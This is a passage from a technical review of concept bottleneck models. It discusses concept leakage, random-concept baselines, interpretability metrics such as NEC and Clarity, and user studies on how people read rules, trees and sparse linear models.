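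A person could still simulate this head from given concept scores, since multiplying a weight by the score for "flea" is no harder than multiplying it by the score for "white belly". They could also answer verification and what-if questions that are stated in numbers. But they couldn't check "kramer" against the photograph, or translate "suppose the wings were darker" into a change of scores.

Leakage can cause the same problem even when the concept names look sensible. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". A reader would conclude that the model relies on age. Accurate concept predictions don't rule this out, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out, because a score can predict youth correctly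 while also carrying other information.

### Why random concepts can classify birds

A CBM with enough concepts can be accurate even if none of them means anything. Srivastava and colleagues prove this for a common design in which an image network turns a photograph into d numbers, its features z. The concept layer computes k concept scores, W_c·z, each a weighted sum of the features, and the head is also linear. The theorem assumes that the concept layer is untrained and that every entry of W_c is drawn at random from a standard normal distribution.

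Let f(z) = wᵀz + b be any linear classifier that works directly on the features. The best linear head on the k random scores approximates f with an expected squared error E(k), where

E(k) ≤ λₘₐₓ · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² if k < d, and E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d.

Here λₘₐₓ is the variance of the features along the direction in which they vary most, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights in w. The bound falls linearly with the number of concepts and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as features.

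The proof treats each random concept as a direction in the d-dimensional space of features. A linear head can only add up multiples of these k directions, so it can reproduce only the part of w that lies within their span. The directions are equally likely to point any way, so on average this part has k/d of w's squared length and the missing part has 1 − k/d. The factor λₘₐₓ limits how much error the missing part can cause. Once k reaches d, the directions span the whole space with probability 1, and the head can reproduce w exactly.

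Srivastava and colleagues use a ResNet-18 with 512 features for birds. With 256 random concepts, the bound is half its value at k = 0, and with 512 it is zero. Accuracy can recover with fewer concepts than the bound suggests, because an error in the scores matters only if it changes which species scores highest. De Santis and colleagues cite earlier studies in which dense heads kept the accuracy of the original network once the number of concepts passed about half the number of features.

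The theorem assumes the head can use every concept for every class, so it doesn't cover sparse heads. Five random directions would capture on average only 5/512 of the squared length of w, or about 1%. But training can pick the five most useful directions for each species, and only an experiment can measure how much accuracy that preserves.

### Random directions at five weights per class

Srivastava and colleagues ran this experiment by training sparse heads on untrained concept layers. The table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5. CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures in ten categories, and CLIP is the image-and-text model that some CBMs use to score concepts.

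| Dataset and image network | Random directions | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |

They argue that a low NEC controls leakage, because the accuracy of random concepts drops quickly as the budget shrinks. Four of the five rows support this, at least in part. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, for example, random directions average 61.97% over the six budgets from 5 to 30 but reach only 41.49% at a budget of 5.

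The first row doesn't support it, because on this dataset limiting the head to five weights per species reduced accuracy less for random directions than for named concepts. There are 512 random directions and 512 features, so by the theorem a dense head on the directions could match a linear classifier on the original features. The original network classifies 76.70% of the birds correctly, so the limit lowers accuracy with random directions by only about eight points. The same limit lowered the label-free CBM's accuracy by about 21 points compared with its original 25 to 35 weights.

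The image network probably explains much of the difference between the two bird rows. The ResNet-18 had already learned to tell these 200 species apart, so even a random mixture of its features carries a lot of information about species. CLIP learned from general images and captions, and random mixtures of its features are much less useful for birds. At the same budget, VLG-CBM beats random directions by 7 points with the ResNet-18 and by 35 with CLIP.

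The label-free CBM may fall below random directions partly because it has fewer concepts to choose from. De Santis and colleagues list 208 concepts for its bird model, compared with 512 random directions. Its concept layer also has to match CLIP's scores for each named concept, a constraint the random directions don't have.

ANEC-5 therefore ranks a bird head whose concepts are meaningless above one whose concepts have some connection to their names. Reporting a random-concept baseline beside each result would show this. But the gap above the baseline wouldn't measure how much of the accuracy comes from meaning, because a trained concept layer can learn to carry information about the label that an untrained one lacks.

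### Random words as concept names

De Santis and colleagues tested trained concept layers by replacing every concept name with "bird" and a random dictionary word, such as "bird pizza". They kept the number of concepts the same and ran the usual pipeline, in which an annotation model marks where each concept appears and the concept layer learns from those marks. The word "bird" can lead the annotation model to mark a nonsense concept as present in at least a few images.

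With random words as concepts, VLG-CBM came close to the accuracy of the original image network at an NCC of about 1.5, or one to two concepts per class score. The cause is class-conditioned annotation, in which the object detector looks for a concept only in images of the species assigned to it. If "bird pizza" is assigned to the Laysan albatross, the detector may wrongly find it in some albatross photographs, but it never looks for it in photographs of gulls. Every image labelled positive for "bird pizza" therefore shows an albatross, so a concept layer that learns to predict the label learns to recognise albatrosses, and the head needs only one weight for that class.

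Real names can have the same problem. If a language model lists "white crown" for ten species but omits an eleventh that also has one, every photograph of the eleventh is labeled as having no white crown. The concept layer then learns something closer to "one of these ten species", but the reader sees a plausible plumage concept with a large weight.

When De Santis and colleagues had the detector search every image for every concept, accuracy dropped substantially for both real and random names. Real names did slightly better than random ones at a low NCC, and raising the NCC again improved accuracy. They estimated that running this search on ImageNet would take about 300 GPU-days, which they considered too much compute.

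Even after the repair, label accuracy is a poor guide to concept quality. De Santis and colleagues measured how well each concept score separates test images with the concept from those without it, on a scale where guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The repaired VLG-CBM averaged only 62% across its bird concepts, yet it identified 69% of the birds at an NCC of 5, where guessing would give 0.5%. Their own model averaged 90% and identified 74% of the birds. Each average relies on labels from that model's own annotation method, so neither average proves that the concepts match what a person would see.

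Their own model was also more accurate with real names than with random words at an NCC between 3 and 5, but the two versions had similar accuracy from about 10 upwards. An NCC of 10 is small compared with the 25 to 35 weights per class of the original label-free CBM, but at that level readers can no longer tell from accuracy whether the names matter.

De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that NCC is not enough to eliminate leakage, because models trained on random words still perform far better than chance. They suggest that more bottleneck layers might make it harder for information to leak. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) takes a related approach, dividing the decision among the nodes of a hierarchy, each with its own concepts. In its analysis, a single concept layer needs on the order of d random concepts to keep the classes separable, while a hierarchy with m nodes needs on the order of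 m·d. The hierarchy makes random concepts less efficient, but it doesn't guarantee that trained concepts mean what their names say.

### Clarity

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, include the correctness of the concepts in the measure itself. Clarity is the harmonic mean of three numbers between 0 and 1:

Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A).

Sparsity S is the share of concepts that are inactive for an image, averaged over images. Precision P is the share of active concepts that are present according to human annotations, and A is the model's accuracy on the label. Clarity is the harmonic mean of the three. For S = 0.9, P = 0.5 and A = 0.8, it is 3 / (1.11 + 2 + 1.25) = 3 / 4.36, or about 0.69, while the ordinary average is 0.73. The harmonic mean is lower because it gives more weight to the smallest number, and it approaches zero if any of the three does.

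They use precision because the more common measure, the share of all concepts marked correctly as present or absent, is easy to inflate. In their bird examples, about 30 of the 312 attributes are present, so a model that marks every attribute absent gets about 90% of them right.

The table shows their main comparison on the bird dataset. All models use the same 312 attributes, even the label-free CBM, which normally gets its concepts from a language model. The two "switched" models learn to turn concepts on or off for each image. One scores the concepts with a predictor trained on human labels and the other with CLIP. A post-hoc CBM adds a concept layer to an already trained network. The last column applies the formula above to the published components.

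| Model | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Published Clarity | Clarity from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched, trained predictor | 77.5% | 0.966 | 0.538 | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| Standard CBM | 61.7% | 0.936 | 0.653 | 0.635 | 0.711 |
| Switched, CLIP | 76.4% | 0.956 | 0.183 | 0.383 | 0.383 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 55.5% | 0.832 | 0.109 | 0.246 | 0.246 |
| Label-free CBM | 74.1% | 0.902 | 0.0006 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

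The two switched models have nearly the same accuracy and sparsity, so counting active concepts would make them look equally readable. But more than half of the active concepts are correct in one model and fewer than a fifth in the other. Another of the CLIP-based models was the most accurate, at 83.2%, but it used about 51 concepts per image, and only 15% of them were correct.

The published lead of the switched model over the standard CBM is less reliable. The standard CBM's published figure of 0.635 matches the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision alone, a version that Panousis and Marcos propose for models not designed to be sparse. With all three components, the two models score 0.717 and 0.711, and without sparsity, both score 0.63. The switched model is 16 points more accurate, but the standard CBM is more often right about the concepts it uses, so someone who wants to check the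 concepts against the photograph would have reason to prefer the standard CBM.

The label-free CBM's precision also needs caution. When the standard CBM treats nearly every attribute as active, its precision is about 0.106, roughly what picking attributes at random would give, and the post-hoc CBM's precision is at that level too. The label-free CBM's precision is 0.0006, more than a hundred times lower, so random mismatches between names and scores can't explain it. The model may systematically activate absent attributes, or the method for deciding which of its scores count as active may not suit this test.

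Because sparsity is a share, it also doesn't show how long the list of active concepts is. A model that uses 5 of 100 concepts per image and one that uses 50 of 1,000 both have a sparsity of 0.95, but the second list is ten times as long. On the bird dataset, a sparsity of 0.966 leaves about 11 of 312 attributes active. On SUN, a dataset of scenes with 102 attributes, the same kind of model has a much lower sparsity, 0.874, but only about 13 attributes are active.

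Clarity also doesn't count weights, nor does the active-concept count of Schrodi and colleagues. With 200 species and 11 active concepts, a head needs 2,200 products if all its weights are nonzero, compared with 1,000 at an NEC of 5.

Panousis and Marcos acknowledge that precision is only a proxy for leakage. Scores of 0.92 and 0.81 for "white belly" both count as correct for two white-bellied species, even if the difference identifies the species. They found that Clarity closely tracks people's trust in the models, but trust doesn't show whether a correct concept also carries hidden information.

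### Measuring the extra information

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures this hidden information with mutual information, written I(a; b), which is the amount that knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. For each concept, the concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares the predicted score ĉᵢ with the true value cᵢ. At its core is the difference

I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y),

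where y is the label. The model's overall score is the average over concepts. For the two white-bellied species, suppose they are equally common and the encoder always gives 0.92 to one and 0.81 to the other. The true value is "present" for both, so it carries no information about which species it is. The predicted score identifies the species completely, which is one bit of information, so the difference is one bit. A second score, interconcept leakage (ICL), makes the same comparison for what pairs of concepts reveal about each other.

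Rounding both scores to "present" would remove the extra information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes hard CBMs as predicting the label from such yes-or-no values. Hard CBMs therefore prevent this form of leakage, but an encoder could still wrongly mark one of the species as lacking a white belly, and that error would help identify the species.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both scores for four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary CBM had a CTL of 0.052, and a probabilistic version had the highest, 0.108. An energy-based model, ECBM, had only 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Its concepts are therefore unlikely to carry extra information about the label, and reading them doesn't explain the prediction.

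Mutual information between continuous scores and labels also has to be estimated. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, 2025) tested another information-based measure, mainly on synthetic data, and found that its stability depended on the classifier used for the estimate. CTL and ICL also need true concept values, which the bird dataset has but most concept lists written by language models lack. The random-word test doesn't need them, but it requires annotating the images and training the model again.

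## Experiments on how people read rules, trees and small linear models

Researchers have tested several of these proxies on people, mostly using rules about imaginary aliens, trees that classify animals and formulas that price apartments. The inputs to these models are plain facts. Everyone knows what "three bathrooms" means, so misnamed or leaky concepts can't affect the results, and the experiments measure only how well people read the step from inputs to output.

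### Longer rule sets and new concepts

Lage and colleagues wrote rule sets by hand and had people use them to recommend food or medicine to aliens. They chose aliens so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Each line linked a condition, such as rainy weather and a grumpy alien, to one or more groups of food or drugs. In the simulation task, participants chose a recommendation that would satisfy the alien. In the verification task, they judged a given recommendation. For what-if questions, they judged whether changing one fact would change how satisfied the alien was with the recommendation.

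The researchers ran three experiments in each setting. One varied the number of lines and the number of terms in each line's output. Another varied the number of intermediate concepts, which are combinations of conditions that several lines reuse. The last varied how often the same condition appeared. They recruited 900 people online and excluded all but 367, almost always for failing the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already use such rules.

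The table gives the fitted effects on response time and on perceived difficulty, which participants rated from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). Where a cell has a range, its ends are the values for the two settings.

| What varied | Sizes tested | Extra seconds per unit | Extra seconds from smallest to largest | Extra difficulty from smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 2, 5, 10 | 1.0–1.2 | 8–9 | 0.4 |
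| Terms in each output | 2, 5 | 1.6–2.4 | 5–7 | 0.3 |
| Intermediate concepts | 1, 3, 5 | 5.9–6.0 | 24 | 0.7–1.0 |
| Appearances of a condition | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.9–1.9 | 3–6 | 0.2 |

New concepts added the most time. Going from one to five added about 24 seconds, nearly three times as much as going from two lines to ten. Repeated conditions had no statistically significant effect on time in either setting. The effects of lines and output terms were significant in only one setting after correction for the number of tests. This is the food setting in the paper's text but the medicine setting in its table. Other results have the same mismatch, so someone probably swapped the labels.

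In half of the questions on intermediate concepts, the rules named each concept and defined it on its own line. In the other half, they spelled out the combination wherever they used it. People were 8 to 13 seconds slower with the named concepts. The definitions added three lines on average, which at about one second per line explains only a small part of the delay. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions made the rules harder to scan. They also cite an experiment by Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes sped up simulation, so familiarity may matter.

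The slower version can therefore have the lower literal count. Suppose four rules all use the same combination of three literals. Spelling it out in each rule takes 12 literals, while defining it once and naming it in each rule takes 3 + 4 = 7. The experiment probably overstates how much such definitions slow people down, because participants had to work through every intermediate concept to reach the answer. In an ordinary rule head, a reader could skip definitions that only concern other species.

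The experiments also don't test the number of literals in a rule's condition, which papers on rule heads usually report. Lage and colleagues lengthened the outputs instead, because people could quickly scan the conditions for relevant facts but had to read the outputs in full. A label head usually gives a single label, so the result for output terms has no direct counterpart there, but the result for lines does because a line corresponds roughly to a rule.

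None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this is why the effects showed up in response time instead. In their pilot studies, time limits made people much less accurate. A reader in a hurry might therefore make more mistakes with a longer rule set rather than spend more time on it.

The choice of task often mattered more than size. In the experiment on lines and output terms, what-if questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation, and participants rated them a full point harder. The odds of a correct answer were about a fifth to a quarter of the odds in simulation. Guessing can't explain the lower accuracy, because what-if questions had two possible answers, while simulation offered a list of options.

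Verification was also slower than simulation, by 4 to 16 seconds depending on the experiment. One would expect it to be faster if people checked only the rules for the proposed answer. Lage and colleagues think participants first worked out the recommendation themselves and then compared it with the one on the screen.

### Counting the operations in a prediction

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* tests the operation count, the number of steps a computer performs to run a model on one input, as a proxy for readability. Unlike a count of lines, it can be used to compare a rule set with a linear model. The researchers counted operations by tracing simplified versions of standard machine-learning programs.

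In a tree, the program looks up each node on the path and checks whether it is a leaf. If it isn't, the program also compares an input with a threshold. A path with d tests visits d + 1 nodes, so

operation count = 2(d + 1) + d = 3d + 2.

This matches the paper's two worked examples, 17 operations for a path with five tests and 32 for a path with ten.

For logistic regression, a linear model that chooses between two labels, participants filled in a worksheet. With k inputs, they had to do k multiplications, k − 1 additions to sum the products and one more addition to include a constant. They then had to convert the total t into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + 2.7⁻ᵗ), and answer "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. The conversion takes four steps (a sign change, a power, an addition and a division) and the comparison takes one, so the total is 2k + 5 steps, or 15 for five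 inputs, although the computer trace may divide the work differently. A reader who knows that the result reaches 0.5 exactly when t reaches 0 can skip the conversion and needs only 2k + 1 steps.

The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried to answer correctly. Each person worked with a tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden units. The data were synthetic, with two to five inputs. Participants first calculated the model's output, then predicted the output after one input changed. The table gives the percentage who answered correctly.

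| Model | Simulation | What-if question | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Every answer was "yes" or "no", so someone guessing had a 50% chance of getting a given question right and a 25% chance of getting both right. If everyone who couldn't do the simulation guessed, about 54% could simulate the tree and 27% the logistic regression. The 27% is low, given that the model had at most five weights and the worksheet listed every step. The researchers suspect that some participants didn't understand the arithmetic tasks. On what-if questions about the neural network, participants did no better than chance.

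People took longer as the operation count rose, but their accuracy fell clearly only with trees. Since a tree's operation count depends only on the number of tests, this result supports path length as a measure just as much as operation count. The counts for the other two kinds of model covered narrower ranges that didn't overlap, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the count from the effect of the model's form. Some people spent more than 30 minutes simulating a neural network. The results suggest that people struggle above about 100 operations, but only the neural networks were that large.

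The count also gives every step the same weight. Multiplying −218 by 0.2 counts as one operation, and so does checking whether a node is a leaf, which a person looking at a diagram does without effort. About two-thirds of a tree's operations are leaf checks and similarly easy lookups, so a tree is probably easier to follow than a linear model with the same count.

The formulas can be extended to the bird heads, where a path with eight tests takes 26 operations. A linear head for 200 species at an NEC of 5 takes 1,000 multiplications, 1,000 additions including the constants, and 199 comparisons to find the highest score. The total of 2,199 is more than twenty times the number of operations at which participants struggled.

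What-if questions took less time than simulation in this experiment, whereas Lage and colleagues found that what-if questions usually took the longest. The order of the tasks probably explains the difference. Participants here had just simulated the same model, and their earlier calculations for the linear model and the neural network were still on the screen.

### Leaves and depth in trees

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, separated the size of a tree from the depth a particular question requires. Their trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles by features such as feathers and backbones. The participants were data-mining researchers, other computing specialists and students, so they had more relevant training than most users. Sixty-nine people did the classification task, and 52 completed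 the whole survey.

| Task | What the participant did | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Found the class the tree gives an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | Identified which features would have to change, or stay the same, for the animal to be in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | Checked whether the tree agrees with a general statement about a class | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
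| Discover | Found the unusual property of a few members of a class | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

Question depth is the depth of the deepest leaf a person needs to reach to answer the question. For classification, this is the length of the path. Piltaver and colleagues compared questions of different depths while keeping the number of leaves and branches per test the same. Deeper classification questions took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and participants rated them as significantly harder in 16 of 18. Depth had no effect on accuracy in this task, where nearly everyone answered correctly. In the other tasks, accuracy fell with depth, but the drop was not statistically significant.

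People also took longer to answer when the tree had more leaves, but only when the question was not trivial. The number of leaves mattered more, relative to question depth, when people had to validate statements or discover unusual properties, because these tasks require reading more of the tree.

Participants also rated how easy whole trees were to understand. Across 11 trees, the average rating correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves and 0.88 with the number of nodes, but only 0.57 with maximum depth. When participants compared two nine-leaf trees, one two tests deep and the other four tests deep, 35% saw no difference and the rest, as a group, did not clearly prefer either tree. Maximum depth, which CBM papers often report, was therefore a poor guide to how readable people found a tree.

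Average path length did better, although Piltaver and colleagues report a related measure instead. Their measure also weights each leaf by its share of the examples, but it adds up the number of branches at each test on the way to the leaf instead of counting the tests. If every test has two branches, it is twice the average path length. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.94. With only 11 trees, this is too close to the 0.97 for the number of leaves to show whether average path length or the number of leaves is the better proxy.

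Both measures leave out some features that strongly affected how easy people found a tree to understand. Participants compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 means that one tree is much easier to understand. On average, they preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by 1.92 points, a diagram to a plain-text version of the same tree by 2.31, and meaningful names for features and classes to meaningless ones by 1.54. Two papers could therefore report the same number of leaves even if people would find one paper's tree much easier to read than the other's.

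People also took longer to check statements with a negation than positive ones, found them harder and made more mistakes. Piltaver and colleagues found that negation had a larger effect than question depth, number of leaves or number of branches. Counts of literals and weights do not measure this effect.

Experience mattered most in the hardest task, where data-mining experts found the unusual property in 89% of cases and students in 64%. Both groups almost always classified correctly, although students made about three times as many mistakes as experts. Finding something new in a tree may therefore take an expert even when the tree is easy to simulate.

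### Tables, rule sets and rule lists

Some experiments compared forms of model instead of sizes. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) tested ways of displaying a model on business students who had never used any of them. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the students classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. The results favoured decision tables in which exactly one column applies to each case. Such a table can repeat the same conditions in many columns, so counting conditions may make it look worse than a tree or a short set of rules.

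Tables may not be better for every task or reader. Lage and colleagues cite the students' results on credit scoring alongside a 1992 study by Subramanian and colleagues, in which people preferred trees to tables in games. Piltaver and colleagues criticise the choice of participants, since inexperienced students may not represent the people who would use such models.

In an experiment that Lage and colleagues cite, people described a model's decision boundaries faster and more accurately from a rule set, whose rules are independent, than from an ordered rule list. The 47 participants, students on a data-mining course, read rules for diagnosing diseases. For some questions, they had to decide whether a few facts were enough to be certain of a diagnosis, for example whether a smoker with a respiratory illness must have lung cancer. In a rule list, a matching rule settles such a question only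 if no earlier rule could apply.

The number of rules would not have predicted this result, because the set had 12 rules and the list had 11. Rule length would have predicted it, but only if each rule in the list also counted the conditions of all the rules before it. Counted that way, the rules averaged 8.5 conditions in the list, compared with 3.2 in the set. The experiment can't separate the effect of ordering the rules from the effects of other differences between the two learned models.

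*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) has the same problem. Its rules let one condition accept several values of a feature, such as "the wing is grey, brown or black". In a usability study, these rule sets were the easiest to use of several rule-based models, judged by correct answers and response time. But they were also smaller and used fewer features, so the result may reflect their size more than their form.

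Opinions about size are less consistent. Piltaver and colleagues describe a survey by Allahyari and Lavesson in which 50 students compared pairs of models and found trees easier to understand than rules. Piltaver and colleagues report that understandability fell as complexity increased in that survey, but Lage and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger models can sometimes be more interpretable. The models the students compared came from several learning programs, so they could differ in content as well as size. In Piltaver and colleagues' own survey, more than 90% of participants preferred the tree with 4 leaves to the one with 10.

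### Simulating a model and noticing its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people who can simulate a model also use it better. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Participants saw either the prediction alone or the weights as well, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

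The two models were almost equally accurate, and their rounded predictions agreed on the ordinary apartments the researchers chose for the test. Every participant saw all eight features of each apartment. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model, not what it predicted.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people learned the task on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. For each new apartment, participants who had a model first guessed its prediction, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature model with its weights guessed its predictions best. People who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with those who saw no weights. Both results held in the second experiment, which used 750 new participants and prices typical of the United States as a whole.

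This suggests that showing more weights than people can use may be worse than showing none. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the groups without weights could still learn from the predictions they saw during training. Even so, eight weights for a single score is far below the 25 to 35 per class that Oikarinen and colleagues called interpretable. The researchers didn't test any number between two and eight, so the results don't show whether a budget of five is small enough.

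Being better able to simulate a model didn't lead people to follow its good predictions more closely. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the clear two-feature model strayed from its predictions about as far as people who saw the eight-feature black box did. Both groups would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's price.

The third experiment measured this with the weight of advice, |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|, where u₁ is a person's estimate before seeing the model's prediction m, and u₂ is the estimate afterwards. Someone who moves from $1.0 million to $1.2 million after seeing a prediction of $1.4 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again, the weight of advice did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box.

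To test whether people notice a model's mistakes, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included apartments with one bedroom and two or three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced these apartments far too high. In the first two experiments, people who saw the model's weights corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment less than people who saw a black box. For the two-bathroom apartment, the groups didn't differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's prediction, but people who saw the weights made larger errors in their final price.

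The harm did not appear in the third experiment, where people priced every apartment before they saw the model. The researchers proposed two explanations for the difference. People who focus on the model's weights may overlook the odd combination of rooms, and people who have just simulated a prediction that is too high may stay close to it in their own estimate. If the second explanation is right, being good at simulating a model can make its mistakes harder to correct.

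The fourth experiment tested the first explanation, using only the two-feature model and not asking anyone to simulate it. As before, without a warning, people who saw the weights corrected the inflated prices less than people who didn't see them, so staying close to a simulated price can't be the only cause. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people corrected the prices more, and the difference between the two groups was no longer significant. This fits the explanation that the weights distracted people from the apartment.

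The harm therefore depends on how the model is presented, and a warning or an independent first estimate can reduce it. But none of the experiments found that visible weights helped people catch these mistakes. Simulation and error detection need separate tests, because a head can help people simulate the model without helping them detect its errors.

Visible weights did help the researchers themselves. They designed the unusual apartments by noticing the model's large weight on bathrooms and working out where it would fail. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. The experiments tested participants only on checking predictions one at a time, not on reading the whole head to find weaknesses.

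### What each proxy predicts

The table sets out the evidence for each proxy, with the range of sizes that researchers tested.

| Proxy | What it predicts | How strongly | Sizes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | Time for simulation, verification and what-if questions | About 1 second per rule, with no clear effect on accuracy | 2–10 rules |
| Path length in a tree | Time and perceived difficulty of simulation | Significant for time in 13 of 18 comparisons | 1–7 tests |
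| Number of leaves | Ratings of the whole tree, and time for harder questions | Correlation of 0.97 with ratings | 3–11 leaves |
| Maximum depth | Ratings of the whole tree | Correlation of 0.57 | 2–7 tests |
| Nonzero weights | Accuracy of simulating a single score | Two weights clearly better than eight, in two experiments | 2 and 8 weights |
| Operation count | Time for simulation and what-if questions | Clear trend for time, but for accuracy only in trees | Up to slightly over 100 operations |

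None of these experiments tested NCC or isolated the number of literals in a rule's condition, although papers on rule heads often use that number to claim readability. The best proxy may also depend on the data. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* describes how Lage, Ross and colleagues used people's response times to choose between trees. The chosen trees scored well on different proxies for different datasets, for example number of nodes for one and average path length for another.

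The experiments cover reading one class or one path better than reading a whole head. Five weights for one species, or a path with seven tests, is within or near the range of sizes tested. A rule head for 200 species needs at least 200 rules, twenty times as many as the largest rule set in the alien experiments. If each extra rule still added one second, simulation would take over three minutes longer than with ten rules. None of these experiments shows whether the time would keep growing at that rate or whether people would give up first.

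## Experiments with people reading concept-based models

Someone who reads a CBM has to connect each concept name to a photograph or a text, which participants in the experiments on aliens, animal trees and apartment prices did not have to do. Researchers have studied this with tasks that range from ticking off concepts to classifying birds with a model's help. Few of these tasks require people to work out what the label head will predict, so people can do well on them even if the head is hard to read.

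### Recognising concepts in a photograph

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested how many concepts people can handle. They explained an ordinary image network, with no concept layer, that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. To do this, they fitted a linear model that predicts the network's label from named objects in the picture, such as "bed" or "sky". This explanation has the same form as a sparse linear head. Their example for a bedroom adds up 37 concepts, with weights from +4.2 for a bed to −0.1 for a flower.

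The researchers recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Most participants saw a photograph, a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and explanations for four possible scenes. They ticked the concepts they could see, and the computer added up their weights and showed a score for each scene. They then chose the scene they thought the network had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead of concepts.

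| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised, of those present | Network's label predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the answer in the last column is the scene that scored highest given the participant's ticks. The computer calculated the scores, so participants didn't simulate the model by hand. The researchers used only photographs for which the correct ticks would produce the network's label, so every wrong answer in these groups came from a mistake in recognising concepts. People who had to do the sums themselves could have made further errors.

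With longer lists, people took about 1.2 seconds more per additional concept and recognised a smaller share of the concepts in the picture. Yet they predicted the network's label about equally well with 8 concepts and with 32, possibly because the additional concepts had small weights. In the bedroom example, 14 of the 37 weights are 0.3 or smaller, so missing one of those concepts would rarely change which scene scores highest.

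List length may not be the only cause of the drop in recognition. A 32-concept list in the study includes "ashcan", "pedestal" and "trade name", which are harder to spot than a wall or the sky. The published share also leaves out absent concepts that people ticked by mistake. Still, length was clearly a burden. The full set of ten photographs was too long and overwhelming for participants with 32 concepts, so the researchers gave them only five.

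These counts aren't directly comparable with NEC, because they cover all four scenes together. With four classes, a head with an NEC of 5 uses between 5 and 20 different concepts, which is within the range of the experiment. With 200 bird species, the model of De Santis and colleagues used 253 concepts at the same NEC. If each concept took 1.2 seconds to check, a person would need about five minutes to check them all for one photograph.

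### Stating a preference

Ramaswamy and colleagues then asked the same participants how many concepts they would like an explanation to use. The options were 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and a chart showed that longer explanations matched the network's prediction more often. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33% of participants), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% wanted 64, which leaves about 12% who chose 4.

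The researchers recommend fewer than 32 concepts and describe 32 as an upper bound on what people can reason with. The evidence for an exact limit is weak. Recognition declined gradually from 8 to 32 concepts, and nobody did the recognition task with 64. The preferences also depended on the chart. One participant chose 16 because longer explanations added little accuracy, and participants might have preferred a different number if the chart had shown accuracy levelling off at four concepts.

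The results also don't settle whether the budget of five weights per class used in NEC comparisons is good or too strict. Most participants wanted more than four concepts when this made the explanation more accurate, so they didn't simply favour the shortest one. But eight concepts shared among four scenes could mean two weights per scene or eight, depending on how many concepts the scenes have in common.

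Srivastava and colleagues had three annotators rate which of two models' explanations they preferred for each of 200 images. VLG-CBM averaged 3.33 and the competing model 2.67, with a standard deviation of 1.54. The two averages add up to 6, which suggests a single five-point scale on which 3 meant no preference. If so, VLG-CBM averaged 0.33 points above the midpoint, about a fifth of a standard deviation. With 600 ratings, a difference of this size is unlikely to be due to chance, but many individual ratings must have favoured the other model.

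Stating a preference also differs from simulating a model because a preference has no right answer. An annotator may prefer "black and white striped head" to "NOT a black and white color scheme" because it fits the picture better, even if they can't calculate either model's score for any species. Both explanations may come from heads with five weights per class and require the same arithmetic. The annotators' ratings are therefore better evidence about the listed concepts than about the head.

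### Judging whether the model is right

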